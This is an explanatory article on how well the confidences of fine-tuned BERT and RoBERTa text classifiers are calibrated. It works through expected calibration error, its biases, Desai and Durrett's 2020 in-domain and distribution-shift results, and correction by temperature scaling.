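# Calibration of pretrained language models such as BERT and RoBERTa, and where it breaks down

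## What it means for a text classifier's confidence to be calibrated

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, along with a probability that the label is correct, called its confidence. The classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often its labels are correct, so that 70% of the labels it assigns with 70% confidence are correct. Researchers have built classifiers for many tasks from the language models BERT (Google, 2018) and RoBERTa (Facebook, 2019). Calibration matters in practice to anyone who uses such a classifier to sort, filter or flag text.

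### From a sentence pair to a confidence

In natural language inference, a classifier decides whether one sentence implies a second (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" implies "Some men are playing a sport", so the correct label is entailment. This pair comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) presented in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed crowd workers the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asked for one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. This produced 570,152 pairs. For about a tenth of them, four more people chose a label, and all five judgments on the soccer pair were entailment.

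BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) is a Transformer, a neural network in which the representation of each word can draw on every other word in the input. Its smaller version has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Devlin and colleagues first trained it on unlabelled text, 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, masked most of them, and trained the network to predict the originals from the text on both sides. They also trained it to predict whether the second of two passages followed the first in the source or came from somewhere else. Neither task needs human labels, so the training text could be very large.

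RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but a different training recipe. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) concluded in *RoBERTa* that BERT was badly undertrained. They trained for longer, in bigger batches, and on more than 160 gigabytes of text, compared with BERT's 16. They also picked new tokens to mask each time the model saw a passage, and dropped next-sentence prediction, the training task that used pairs of passages.

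Adding one small layer turns either model into a classifier. BERT takes the two sentences as a single sequence, with a special marker in front and another between them. After BERT's last layer, each position in the sequence has a vector of 768 numbers. The new layer multiplies the front marker's vector by a matrix with one row per label, producing a raw score, called a logit, for each label. For three labels, the matrix has 2,304 weights. Fine-tuning trains these new weights together with all the old ones on labelled pairs.

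Suppose the logits for the soccer pair are 4 for entailment, 1 for neutral and −1 for contradiction. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. The three powers are 54.6, 2.7 and 0.4, which give probabilities of 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006. The classifier therefore predicts entailment with a confidence of 0.947. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Entailment's logit is 3 higher than neutral's, so entailment is *e*³, or about 20, times as probable.

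### Calibration, reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Nobody can tell from the soccer pair alone whether 0.947 was the right confidence. The answer was correct, and it would have been just as correct at 0.6. Calibration is a property of many predictions taken together. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

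where Ŷ is the predicted label, Y the correct one and P̂ the confidence. The probability on the left runs over the cases that the classifier meets. Calibration therefore belongs to a classifier and a source of data jointly, and a model can be calibrated on photo captions and overconfident on some other kind of text.

This condition is the usual one, and it concerns only the top label. A stricter condition would require every probability in the output to be calibrated, which matters in some uses. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a diagnosis with a 50% chance of a benign tumour and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer, where the patient has good reason to care about the 10%.

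Researchers check calibration on real data by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and computing the accuracy in each bin. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A perfectly calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean overconfidence. With three labels, the top probability cannot fall below one third, so the lowest three of ten equal bins stay empty. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap at the low end may come from only a few predictions.

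Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

There are M bins and n predictions, |B_m| is the number of predictions in bin m, and acc and conf are the accuracy and the mean confidence in that bin. It was still the most common measure of calibration in 2025, according to *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025). Here is the calculation for a hundred predictions in two groups:

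| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 72 | 0.90 | +5 points | 0.8 × 5 = 4 points |
| 0.60 | 20 | 13 | 0.65 | −5 points | 0.2 × 5 = 1 point |

The ECE is 5 points, but mean confidence over the whole hundred is 88% and accuracy is 85%, a difference of 3 points. The overall difference is smaller because the classifier is overconfident in the upper group and underconfident in the lower one, so the two gaps partly cancel. They cannot cancel in ECE, which averages the absolute size of each gap. ECE therefore has no sign, and a value of 5 can reflect either overconfidence or underconfidence.

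### How the bins change the estimate

Cancellation returns when both groups fall in the same bin. With a single bin for all hundred predictions, the ECE above drops from 5 points to 3. Kumar and colleagues proved more generally that, with unlimited data, binning can hide calibration error but never add any. They also measured a metric closely related to ECE on a recalibrated image classifier. Fifteen bins gave about 2 points, but finer bins showed that the true value was at least twice that.

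Test sets are finite, however, and small bins are noisy. In the worked example, 20 predictions at 60% confidence should give 12 right answers, and there were 13, so a single answer accounts for that group's entire 5-point gap. A perfectly calibrated classifier with the same hundred confidences would still get an ECE of a little over 3 points on average, because chance deviations in either direction add to it. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) ran a million simulations of a perfectly calibrated model with 15 bins and found that ECE was substantially above zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which makes it hard to show that a model's error is only 1 or 2 points.

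The estimate of calibration error also depends on the kind of bin. Equal-width bins divide the confidence scale into equal intervals, while equal-mass bins each hold the same number of predictions. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) observe in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that neural networks tend to be very confident, so most of their predictions fall into one or two equal-width bins. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins give estimates closer to the true calibration error, and that the best number of these bins grows with the size of the test set. In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, Futami and Fujisawa (2024) later derived bounds on the bias of both kinds and used them to find an optimal number of bins.

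Studies use different bins to compute ECE. Guo and colleagues used 15 equal-width bins. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, used 10 bins for BERT and RoBERTa, and Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used 100 equal-mass bins. An ECE of 2 points therefore does not mean quite the same thing in each study. Comparing models within one study is safer, but Nixon and colleagues found that the ranking of correction methods could change drastically with the choice of measure.

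### Calibration and telling right answers from wrong

Calibration does not measure how well a classifier's confidences help users choose which answers to double-check. If a classifier gave all hundred predictions in the table a confidence of 85%, its ECE would be zero, because 85 of them are right, but users could not tell which answers were more likely to be wrong. The original confidences are more useful despite their 5-point error, because answers in the upper group are right 90% of the time and those in the lower group only 65%.

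A classifier's confidence can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. This would happen if the classifier gave 99% to all its right answers and 98% to all its wrong ones, and made many mistakes.

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tried the constant-confidence trick on a popular image classifier with an accuracy of 85.14%. They replaced every confidence on the test images with the average accuracy estimated on held-out images. ECE fell from 9.42 points to 0.18, whereas temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all logits by one number, reduced it only to 2.59. Accuracy stayed the same because the trick left the predicted labels unchanged, so the result would look like a large improvement in a paper that reported only accuracy and ECE. Chidambaram and Ge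 list Desai and Durrett's study among several influential ones that reported only those two measures, though they say they do not question the advances those papers made.

A score that depends on both qualities detects the trick. One is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The predictions in the table have a Brier score of 0.120, of which 0.0025 comes from miscalibration and 0.1175 from the mixture of right and wrong answers within each group. The classifier that always gives 85% has no miscalibration, but its Brier score is worse, at 0.1275. In Chidambaram and Ge's experiment, the trick showed up in the logarithmic loss, which more than doubled, from 0.65 to 1.45.

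### What training rewards

The Brier score and the logarithmic loss are proper scoring rules. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) quotes Winkler and Murphy's 1968 definition, which calls a rule proper if the only way for assessors to maximise their expected score is to report the probabilities they really hold. This matters for BERT because fine-tuning minimises the logarithmic loss, usually called cross-entropy.

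For a single example, cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The soccer pair costs 0.055, and would have cost about 5.05 if the correct label had been contradiction. Now imagine a large group of pairs that the network cannot tell apart, of which 70% are entailments and the rest neutral. If the classifier gives entailment a probability *p* and neutral the remainder, its average loss is

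$$-0.7 \ln p - 0.3 \ln(1-p).$$

If a binary classifier assigns confidence *p* to predictions that are correct 70% of the time, its expected log loss is −0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*). This is 0.69 at *p* = 0.5, 0.61 at *p* = 0.7 and 0.93 at *p* = 0.95. Setting the derivative to zero confirms that the minimum is at *p* = 0.7, so confidence above or below that value increases the expected loss.

That argument depends on an endless supply of fresh examples. Fine-tuning goes through a fixed set several times, and a network with 110 million parameters can fit nearly every label in it. After that, the easiest way to reduce the loss further is to enlarge the logits. Doubling those of the soccer pair to 8, 2 and −2 keeps the same label but raises the confidence from 0.947 to 0.997 and lowers the loss from 0.055 to 0.003. Enlarging the logits adds little loss on the training set because the model gets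 hardly any of those examples wrong. It gets some new pairs wrong, and the inflated confidence increases the loss on each of them.

Guo and colleagues found that, late in the training of a 110-layer image network, its logarithmic loss on test images got worse while its error rate on the same images fell from 29% to 27%. The network was becoming less well calibrated as it became more accurate, so someone watching only accuracy would have had no reason to stop training.

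A classifier can be overconfident without memorising its training set. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved that logistic regression, a very simple classifier, is overconfident at every confidence level, even when the data follow a logistic model and examples far outnumber parameters. The excess confidence is roughly proportional to the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, so ten times the data cuts it to about a tenth. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and no regularisation (no penalty on large weights), so it applies to BERT only by analogy, but it suggests that a small training set can itself contribute to overconfidence.

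Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) note in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that minimizing a proper loss does not guarantee calibration, even with unlimited data, if the model is too rigid to express the right probabilities. Their main theorem shows that a classifier is close to calibrated exactly when no simple, smooth adjustment of its output probabilities would reduce its loss by much. A deep network could implement such an adjustment with a few of its own layers, so a thoroughly trained one has probably already made any that would help much, which would leave it close to calibrated.

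The condition has to hold for the loss on new data, but training reduces the loss on the training data. The two losses are nearly the same when the training set is huge, but can differ greatly when it is small. Błasiok and colleagues offer this as a heuristic explanation of why some generations of networks are calibrated and others are not. If it is right, the calibration of a fine-tuned BERT should depend heavily on how many labelled examples it was trained on. SNLI has 550,152 training pairs, while many practical tasks have a few thousand.

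### The expectation from image networks

Researchers first studied BERT's calibration before any of this theory from the 2020s was available. They did have the study by Guo and colleagues, which suggested overconfidence. In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on tasks with two labels. Guo and colleagues repeated the check on the much larger networks of the 2010s. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, an old five-layer network had an ECE of 4.85 points, and a modern 110-layer one had 16.53. The modern network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy.

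Most of the other networks they tested had an ECE between 4 and 10 points, including text classifiers for movie reviews and for one of two news collections. On the second news collection, ECE was only 0.85 points, but the classifier made very few errors there. In their image networks, ECE grew with depth and width, and it also grew when they weakened weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. They did not claim to have shown what caused the miscalibration.

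That pattern did not hold for later image networks. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image networks and found that some of the newest and most accurate were among the best calibrated. In 2020, Desai and Durrett tested whether the pattern held for BERT. BERT had 110 million parameters, while ESIM, an earlier network for natural language inference, had 4 million, so Guo and colleagues' findings suggested that BERT would be more accurate than its predecessors but also more overconfident.

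## BERT and RoBERTa on inference, paraphrase and commonsense questions

Desai and Durrett fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa for three tasks: natural language inference, paraphrase detection, and choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene. For each task, they trained the models on one dataset, then tested them on held-out examples from that dataset (in-domain) and on a second dataset the models had never trained on (out-of-domain). Many earlier studies of changing domains had used sentiment analysis. Desai and Durrett chose tasks where accuracy drops much further out-of-domain, because that is where users most need a classifier to avoid confident mistakes.

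### Three tasks, each with two datasets

For inference, the models trained on 549,368 pairs from SNLI, in which the first sentence of every pair is a photo caption. The out-of-domain pairs came from the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MNLI, 2018), which uses the same three labels but draws on several kinds of text, including fiction. For example, MNLI pairs "The Old One always comforted Ca'daan, except today" with "Ca'daan knew the Old One very well", and the correct label is neutral. Captions describe a single visible moment, so SNLI contains few sentences about habits and relationships for a model to learn from.

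For paraphrase detection, the models trained on 363,871 pairs of questions from the website Quora, taken from the Quora Question Pairs (QQP) dataset. "How can I be a good geologist?" and "What should I do to be a great geologist?" count as equivalent. The out-of-domain pairs were tweets from TwitterPPDB, which Lan, Qiu and colleagues (2017) built in *A Continuously Growing Dataset of Sentential Paraphrases*. They found candidate pairs by looking for tweets that linked to the same news article, then had six crowd workers judge each pair and took the majority's decision. Desai and Durrett mistakenly write that a shared link is enough for tweets to count as paraphrases. For the tweet "Samsung halts production of its Galaxy Note 7 as battery problems linger", a tweet reporting that Samsung has temporarily suspended production is a paraphrase, but a joke that the phone can't explode if Samsung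 doesn't build it is not. Only about a fifth of the pairs in Lan and colleagues' test set are paraphrases, so a classifier that always answered "no" would be right about 80% of the time.

The commonsense questions come from *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018), which used consecutive captions from online videos and films. The model is given the first caption and the start of the second, and has to pick the right ending from four. In one question, a woman on stage takes a seat at the piano. In the right ending, she nervously sets her fingers on the keys, and in a wrong one, she sits on a bench as her sister plays with a doll. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and a filter kept those that simple classifiers of writing style could not tell from real ones. Desai and Durrett trained their models on 73,547 of these questions.

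BERT soon reached more than 86% on SWAG. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found that it still got 74.8% when they showed it only the endings, so much of its success came from differences between human and machine writing. They built the HellaSwag dataset to remove those differences. They used a better language model to write the wrong endings and a large version of BERT to filter them, and they added passages from the how-to site WikiHow to the video captions. People answer 95.6% of the questions correctly. In one question, an article advises blaming technology for unfinished homework, and the sensible continuation is that most people, including teachers, have had technical trouble. Large BERT, even after training on HellaSwag, gave that ending a probability of 29.1% and gave 61.5% to one about flying at high speed on a plane.

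### Models and training

Desai and Durrett compared the base-size versions of BERT and RoBERTa with two older networks, ESIM and the much smaller Decomposable Attention model (DA), which has 382,000 parameters. The older two benefit from unlabelled text only in representing single words, and researchers usually describe them as not pretrained. Both start from GloVe, a fixed table of word vectors computed from how often words occur together in a large body of text.

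Desai and Durrett trained BERT and RoBERTa for at most three passes over the data, ending earlier if results on a development set stopped improving. They did not tune any other settings. They split each dataset's original development set in half, kept one half for development and tested on the other. The test halves range from 4,907 pairs for MNLI to 20,217 for QQP. They fine-tuned each model five times from different random starts, computed ECE with 10 bins and averaged the results. The figures below use the models' uncorrected confidences. Accuracy is in per cent and ECE in percentage points.

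| Trained on → shifted to | Model | In-domain accuracy | In-domain ECE | Out-of-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MNLI | DA | 84.63 | 1.02 | 57.12 | 8.79 |
| | ESIM | 88.32 | 1.33 | 60.91 | 12.78 |
| | BERT | 90.04 | 2.54 | 73.52 | 7.03 |
| | RoBERTa | 91.23 | 1.93 | 78.79 | 3.62 |
| QQP → TwitterPPDB | DA | 85.85 | 3.37 | 83.36 | 9.79 |
| | ESIM | 87.75 | 3.65 | 84.00 | 8.38 |
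| | BERT | 90.27 | 2.71 | 87.63 | 8.51 |
| | RoBERTa | 91.11 | 2.33 | 86.72 | 9.55 |
| SWAG → HellaSWAG | DA | 46.80 | 5.98 | 32.48 | 40.37 |
| | ESIM | 52.09 | 7.01 | 32.08 | 19.57 |
| | BERT | 79.40 | 2.49 | 34.48 | 12.62 |
| | RoBERTa | 82.45 | 1.76 | 41.68 | 11.93 |

### In-domain results

BERT's in-domain ECE was between 2.5 and 2.7 points on all three tasks, and RoBERTa's was between 1.8 and 2.3. These figures are low compared with the 4 to 10 points of most of Guo and colleagues' networks. Neither model was worse calibrated on SWAG than on SNLI, although SWAG is much harder and has about a seventh as many training examples.

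The benefit of pretraining varies more between datasets. It is large on SWAG, where the older networks had an ECE of 6 or 7 points and were right only about half the time, but only about a point on QQP. On SNLI the older networks were better calibrated than BERT and RoBERTa, and DA, the smallest and least accurate model, had the lowest ECE in the table. By a rough calculation, a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE between half a point and one point on 4,923 test pairs by chance alone, so DA's 1.02 is barely distinguishable from perfect calibration.

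Desai and Durrett also observe that, without pretraining, the more complex model was worse calibrated, and that BERT and RoBERTa broke this pattern. The more complex model, ESIM, had a higher in-domain ECE than DA on every task, but only by 0.3 points on SNLI and QQP and one point on SWAG. Out-of-domain, ESIM was better calibrated than DA on TwitterPPDB and HellaSWAG. Two models are too few to establish a relationship between complexity and calibration. The finding about BERT and RoBERTa is firmer because it doesn't depend on a trend among the older models. Both have at least 27 times as many parameters as ESIM, yet they had a lower ECE on two of the three tasks.

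### Out-of-domain results

All four models were worse calibrated out-of-domain than in-domain on every task. According to the abstract, the pretrained models' out-of-domain calibration error "can be as much as 3.5x lower" than the baselines'. That figure comes from comparing RoBERTa with ESIM on MNLI, where their errors were 3.62 and 12.78 points. It is the table's most favourable comparison between a pretrained model and an older network. On the same data, RoBERTa's error was 2.4 times lower than DA's, while BERT's was 1.8 times lower than ESIM's and 1.25 times lower than DA's.

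On HellaSWAG, DA's expected calibration error (ECE) was 40 points, 3.4 times RoBERTa's. DA is a weak baseline there, since it answered only 32% of questions correctly and guessing would get 25%. ESIM was about as inaccurate as DA but had half its ECE, which was still 1.6 times RoBERTa's.

Pretraining did not clearly improve calibration on TwitterPPDB. ESIM had the lowest ECE, at 8.38 points, followed by BERT at 8.51, RoBERTa at 9.55 and DA at 9.79. This was the only dataset on which RoBERTa was less accurate and worse calibrated than BERT. Overall, pretraining helped calibration on two of the three shifts, though how much depended heavily on the baseline. Later accounts tend to omit these qualifications. For example, the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites the study for the finding that models like BERT and RoBERTa are well calibrated under fine-tuning, which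 is true only of the in-domain results.

### Accuracy loss as a guide to calibration loss

One might expect a model's calibration to suffer most where its accuracy does. The two pretrained models followed that pattern only in part:

| Shift | Model | Accuracy lost (points) | ECE added (points) | ECE multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MNLI | BERT | 16.5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| | RoBERTa | 12.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
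| QQP → TwitterPPDB | BERT | 2.6 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| | RoBERTa | 4.4 | 7.2 | 4.1 |
| SWAG → HellaSWAG | BERT | 44.9 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| | RoBERTa | 40.8 | 10.2 | 6.8 |

RoBERTa lost more accuracy on MNLI than on TwitterPPDB (about 12 points versus 4), but its ECE less than doubled on MNLI and quadrupled on TwitterPPDB. BERT shows the same pattern less strongly. DA also lost more accuracy on MNLI (27.5 points versus 2.5), but its ECE was a point higher on TwitterPPDB.

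This is possible because calibration depends on what happens to confidence as well as to accuracy. If both fall by the same amount, the model makes more mistakes but remains about as well calibrated as before. The published figures allow a rough check. The difference between mean confidence and accuracy can never be larger than ECE:

$$|\text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}| \le \text{ECE}.$$

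Mean confidence can differ from accuracy by no more than the ECE, so RoBERTa's mean confidence was at least 91.23 − 1.93 = 89.3% on SNLI and at most 78.79 + 3.62 = 82.4% on MNLI. Its confidence fell by at least 6.9 points while its accuracy fell by 12, so its confidence partly reflected the greater difficulty of the MNLI sentences. By the same calculation, its confidence fell by at least 27 points from SWAG to HellaSWAG, while its accuracy fell by 41. Its ECE of 12 points on HellaSWAG is poor, but it would have been about 40 if its confidence had stayed at the SWAG level.

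Confidence does not seem to have fallen on the tweets. The correction that Desai and Durrett fitted for TwitterPPDB lowers RoBERTa's confidences, so the model was mainly overconfident there. If it was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 96%, the sum of its accuracy (86.72%) and its calibration error (9.55 points). In that case RoBERTa was more confident on the unfamiliar tweets than on QQP, where its mean confidence was at most 93.4%, even though it was less accurate on the tweets.

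Desai and Durrett do not explain the result, but how Lan and colleagues built the dataset suggests two possible causes. Their paraphrases share fewer words than those in an older collection of news sentences, so a model that has learned to rely on shared wording could reject many of them with high confidence. The tweets' labels are also debatable. In a sample of 300 pairs, the crowd workers' majority missed 21% of the pairs that an expert judged to be paraphrases, and the expert rejected 13% of those that the majority accepted. If the people labelling the new data used a different standard for what counts as a paraphrase, a model can lose calibration even if it understands the tweets just as well.

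Accuracy is also a poor measure of how far the tweets differ from the Quora questions. If paraphrases were about as common in Desai and Durrett's test half as in Lan and colleagues' test set, RoBERTa's 86.7% accuracy on the tweets was only about 7 points better than always answering "no". A small drop in accuracy on new data is therefore no evidence that the confidences are still reliable. Checking them requires labelled examples from the new source.

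### Results on the other half of the data

An appendix to the study gives BERT's and RoBERTa's results on the development halves, and some of them are very different:

| Test data | BERT: ECE on test half | BERT: ECE on development half | RoBERTa: ECE on test half | RoBERTa: ECE on development half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.54 | 3.43 | 1.93 | 1.18 |
| QQP | 2.71 | 4.68 | 2.33 | 3.09 |
| SWAG | 2.49 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 3.02 |
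| MNLI | 7.03 | 8.18 | 3.62 | 1.41 |
| TwitterPPDB | 8.51 | 11.30 | 9.55 | 9.57 |
| HellaSWAG | 12.62 | 2.24 | 11.93 | 5.71 |

BERT's ECE was lower on the development half of HellaSWAG than on the SWAG questions it had trained for, although it answered only 38% of the HellaSWAG questions correctly. RoBERTa's accuracy was 59% on one half of HellaSWAG and 42% on the other. Two random halves of about 5,000 questions should differ by around one point, so chance cannot explain a 17-point gap. Either the halves contain different material or the figures come from different fine-tuned models.

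HellaSWAG's questions come from two sources, so its two halves may contain different material. Zellers and colleagues report that the validation set has about 3,200 questions from video captions and 6,800 from WikiHow, and that a large BERT trained on SWAG got only 28% of the WikiHow questions right. If the set was split without shuffling, one half would have most of the caption questions and be much easier. That would not explain the difference on QQP, where each half has more than 20,000 pairs and BERT's ECE was still 2 points higher on one than on the other. Desai and Durrett do not say how they divided the data, or whether the appendix figures are averages over five runs.

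The in-domain conclusion holds across both halves, though the ECE ranges widen to 2.5 to 4.7 points for BERT and 1.2 to 3.1 for RoBERTa. The out-of-domain figures need more caution, because HellaSWAG has the largest calibration errors in the main table, yet on the development half BERT was better calibrated there than on any other dataset. TwitterPPDB is the only shift on which both models had an ECE above 8 points on both halves, even though it reduced their accuracy the least.

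### Limits of the design

Comparing BERT with ESIM cannot isolate the effect of pretraining, because the two models also differ in architecture and size, and Desai and Durrett did not train a Transformer of BERT's size from scratch. They attribute RoBERTa's lower in-domain ECE compared with BERT to its more thorough pretraining, but they also fine-tuned it differently, with batches of 32 examples instead of 16, half the learning rate, and a weight decay of 0.1 where BERT had none. Weight decay affected calibration in Guo and colleagues' image networks, so the fine-tuning settings could account for part of the difference.

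Each model was trained with a single recipe, and other recipes can give different results. *UAT-LITE* (2026) reports an ECE of 8.16 points on MNLI for an uncorrected fine-tuned BERT, averaged over five runs. That is higher than the 7.03 points for Desai and Durrett's BERT, which was not trained on MNLI. The difference may come from the recipe, the amount of training data or how ECE was measured, but fine-tuning BERT clearly does not guarantee an in-domain ECE of 2 or 3 points.

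The smallest training set, SWAG's, had more than 73,000 examples. The theory and the results for simple classifiers suggest that calibration should be worse with far fewer, but Desai and Durrett did not test this. They also did not test the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. They used only one out-of-domain dataset for each task, so the differences between the three shifts could come from the tasks, the particular datasets or how much the training and out-of-domain data differ. They report means over five runs without the spread, so it is hard to tell whether a gap like the one between 8.51 and 9.55 on TwitterPPDB would persist in another five runs.

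### Tests with later models

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole experiment with ModernBERT, a successor of BERT with a revised architecture. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) reports the fine-tuned base-size model's accuracy on two of the datasets, 92.1% on QQP and 89.1% on MNLI, but gives no calibration figures. The QQP accuracy is only about a point above RoBERTa's result from 2020.

Stekel (2026) ran the closest test of that family in *Joint or Per-Option?*, training six encoders of ModernBERT's design with 17 million to 1 billion parameters. These models read a text together with a list of possible answers and give each answer a probability. Stekel trained them on hundreds of sources at once, then compared tasks from those sources with tasks from other sources. On 22 text-classification datasets, 18 of them represented in training, average ECE ranged from 2.2 to 8.6 points across the six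 models. On a broader benchmark of 209 tasks, 145 of them new to the models, it ranged from 6.9 to 19.1.

On those 145 new tasks, none of the six models had a better Brier score than a uniform guess, and Stekel concludes that they were overconfident. This agrees with the general pattern of 2020, but there are exceptions here too. On the four text-classification datasets new to the models, ECE ranged from 1.3 to 16.1 points, and two of the six models had a lower ECE there than over all 22 datasets. Some of the difference between the two benchmarks may also come from how ECE was measured, because Stekel averaged it over individual tasks, and small tasks inflate ECE.

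Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested calibration on inference with SNLI pairs and HANS, an adversarial set in which shortcuts such as counting shared words often lead to the wrong label. The models were adapted from a much larger text-generating model to return probabilities for a fixed list of answers, and were not encoders like BERT. Those with at least 4 billion parameters had an ECE of 3.0 to 8.7 points on HANS, similar to the range between RoBERTa and BERT on MNLI. With 300 examples per dataset, chance alone could add a point or more to these figures.

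Recent results on a very different kind of text give some support to the low in-domain calibration errors reported in 2020. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) tested BERT models that judge whether a scan report contains an error. With 10 bins, models with six or more layers had an ECE of 2.7 to 3.3 points, while a four-layer model had 16.5. The ranking of the models was the same for any number of bins from 5 to 50. Fonseca, Prenassi and colleagues (2026), in *When High Accuracy Hides Poor Calibration*, dispute that such figures show good calibration, because a model that is nearly always right can have a low ECE and still be far too confident in its mistakes.

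## Correcting confidence with temperature scaling and label smoothing

Desai and Durrett also tested two ways of correcting BERT's and RoBERTa's confidences. Temperature scaling adjusts a classifier's probabilities after training, while label smoothing changes the targets used during training. Temperature scaling brought in-domain ECE below 1.2 points but did almost nothing on HellaSWAG. Label smoothing greatly reduced ECE on HellaSWAG but increased it on every in-domain test.

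### How temperature scaling works

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here z_k is the logit of label k and p_k is its corrected probability. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, one below 1 raises it, and T = 1 changes nothing. For a question with four possible endings and logits of 4, 1, 0 and 0, the probabilities are:

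| T | First ending | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1.10 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2.77 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Temperature scaling never changes which class is most probable, so it doesn't affect a classifier's accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that it is the only correction linear in the logits with this property.

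With more than two labels, though, changing the temperature can change which of two answers has the higher confidence. Logits of 2.2, 0, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 0.75, and logits of 1, 0, −10 and −10 give 0.73. At T = 2.77, the first falls to 0.42 and the second to 0.58, because the first has three alternatives with non-negligible probability and the second has one. Temperature scaling can therefore affect which answers a user double-checks, even though it doesn't change the answers.

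The usual way to choose T is to minimise cross-entropy on held-out labelled examples. Mattei and Loureiro show that this is easy, because the loss is a convex function of 1/T and has a single minimum as long as the classifier makes at least one mistake on those examples. At the minimum,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} -\ln p(y_i) \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{k} -p_{ik} \ln p_{ik}.$$

The left side is the classifier's average loss on the correct labels y_i. The right side is the average loss it would have if its probabilities were correct. An overconfident classifier has a higher loss than its probabilities imply, and raising T brings the two sides together. If the held-out set is so small that it contains no mistakes, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, which pushes the confidence of every answer toward 100%. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping T at or above 1 to prevent this.

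Temperature scaling has been traced to the statistician David Cox, who used the idea in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated. Guo and colleagues, who knew of no earlier use in calibration, made it popular in 2017. It cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of their 110-layer image network from 16.53 points to 1.26. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method that fits a matrix of weights to the logits, raised the error to 25.49 points because it had far too many parameters for the held-out set. On text, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a movie-review classifier from 6.63 points to 1.84, and that of a news classifier from 8.02 to 4.11.

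*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes temperature scaling as the simplest and most effective way to correct the confidence of encoder models such as BERT. However, Guo and colleagues stated the important assumption that the held-out and test examples came from the same distribution.

### Corrected results for BERT and RoBERTa

Desai and Durrett chose the temperature T by minimizing calibration error instead of cross-entropy. They tried every value from 0.01 to 5 in steps of 0.01 on the in-domain development half, then applied the best one to both the in-domain and out-of-domain test halves.

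In-domain, RoBERTa's ECE fell from 1.76–2.33 points to 0.76–0.88, and BERT's fell from about 2.5 to 0.85–1.14. On SNLI, which has 4,923 test pairs, a perfectly calibrated classifier could have an ECE as high as RoBERTa's corrected 0.84 by chance alone.

Out-of-domain, the benefit varied greatly. Desai and Durrett also report the temperature that would have been best for each dataset, which makes the reason visible:

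| Shift | Model | Best T in-domain | Best T out-of-domain | Out-of-domain ECE, uncorrected | Out-of-domain ECE, corrected with in-domain T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MNLI | BERT | 1.20 | 1.41 | 7.03 | 3.61 |
| | RoBERTa | 1.16 | 1.25 | 3.62 | 1.46 |
| QQP → TwitterPPDB | BERT | 1.34 | 2.91 | 8.51 | 7.15 |
| | RoBERTa | 1.39 | 2.79 | 9.55 | 7.86 |
| SWAG → HellaSWAG | BERT | 0.99 | 3.61 | 12.62 | 12.83 |
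| | RoBERTa | 1.10 | 2.77 | 11.93 | 11.22 |

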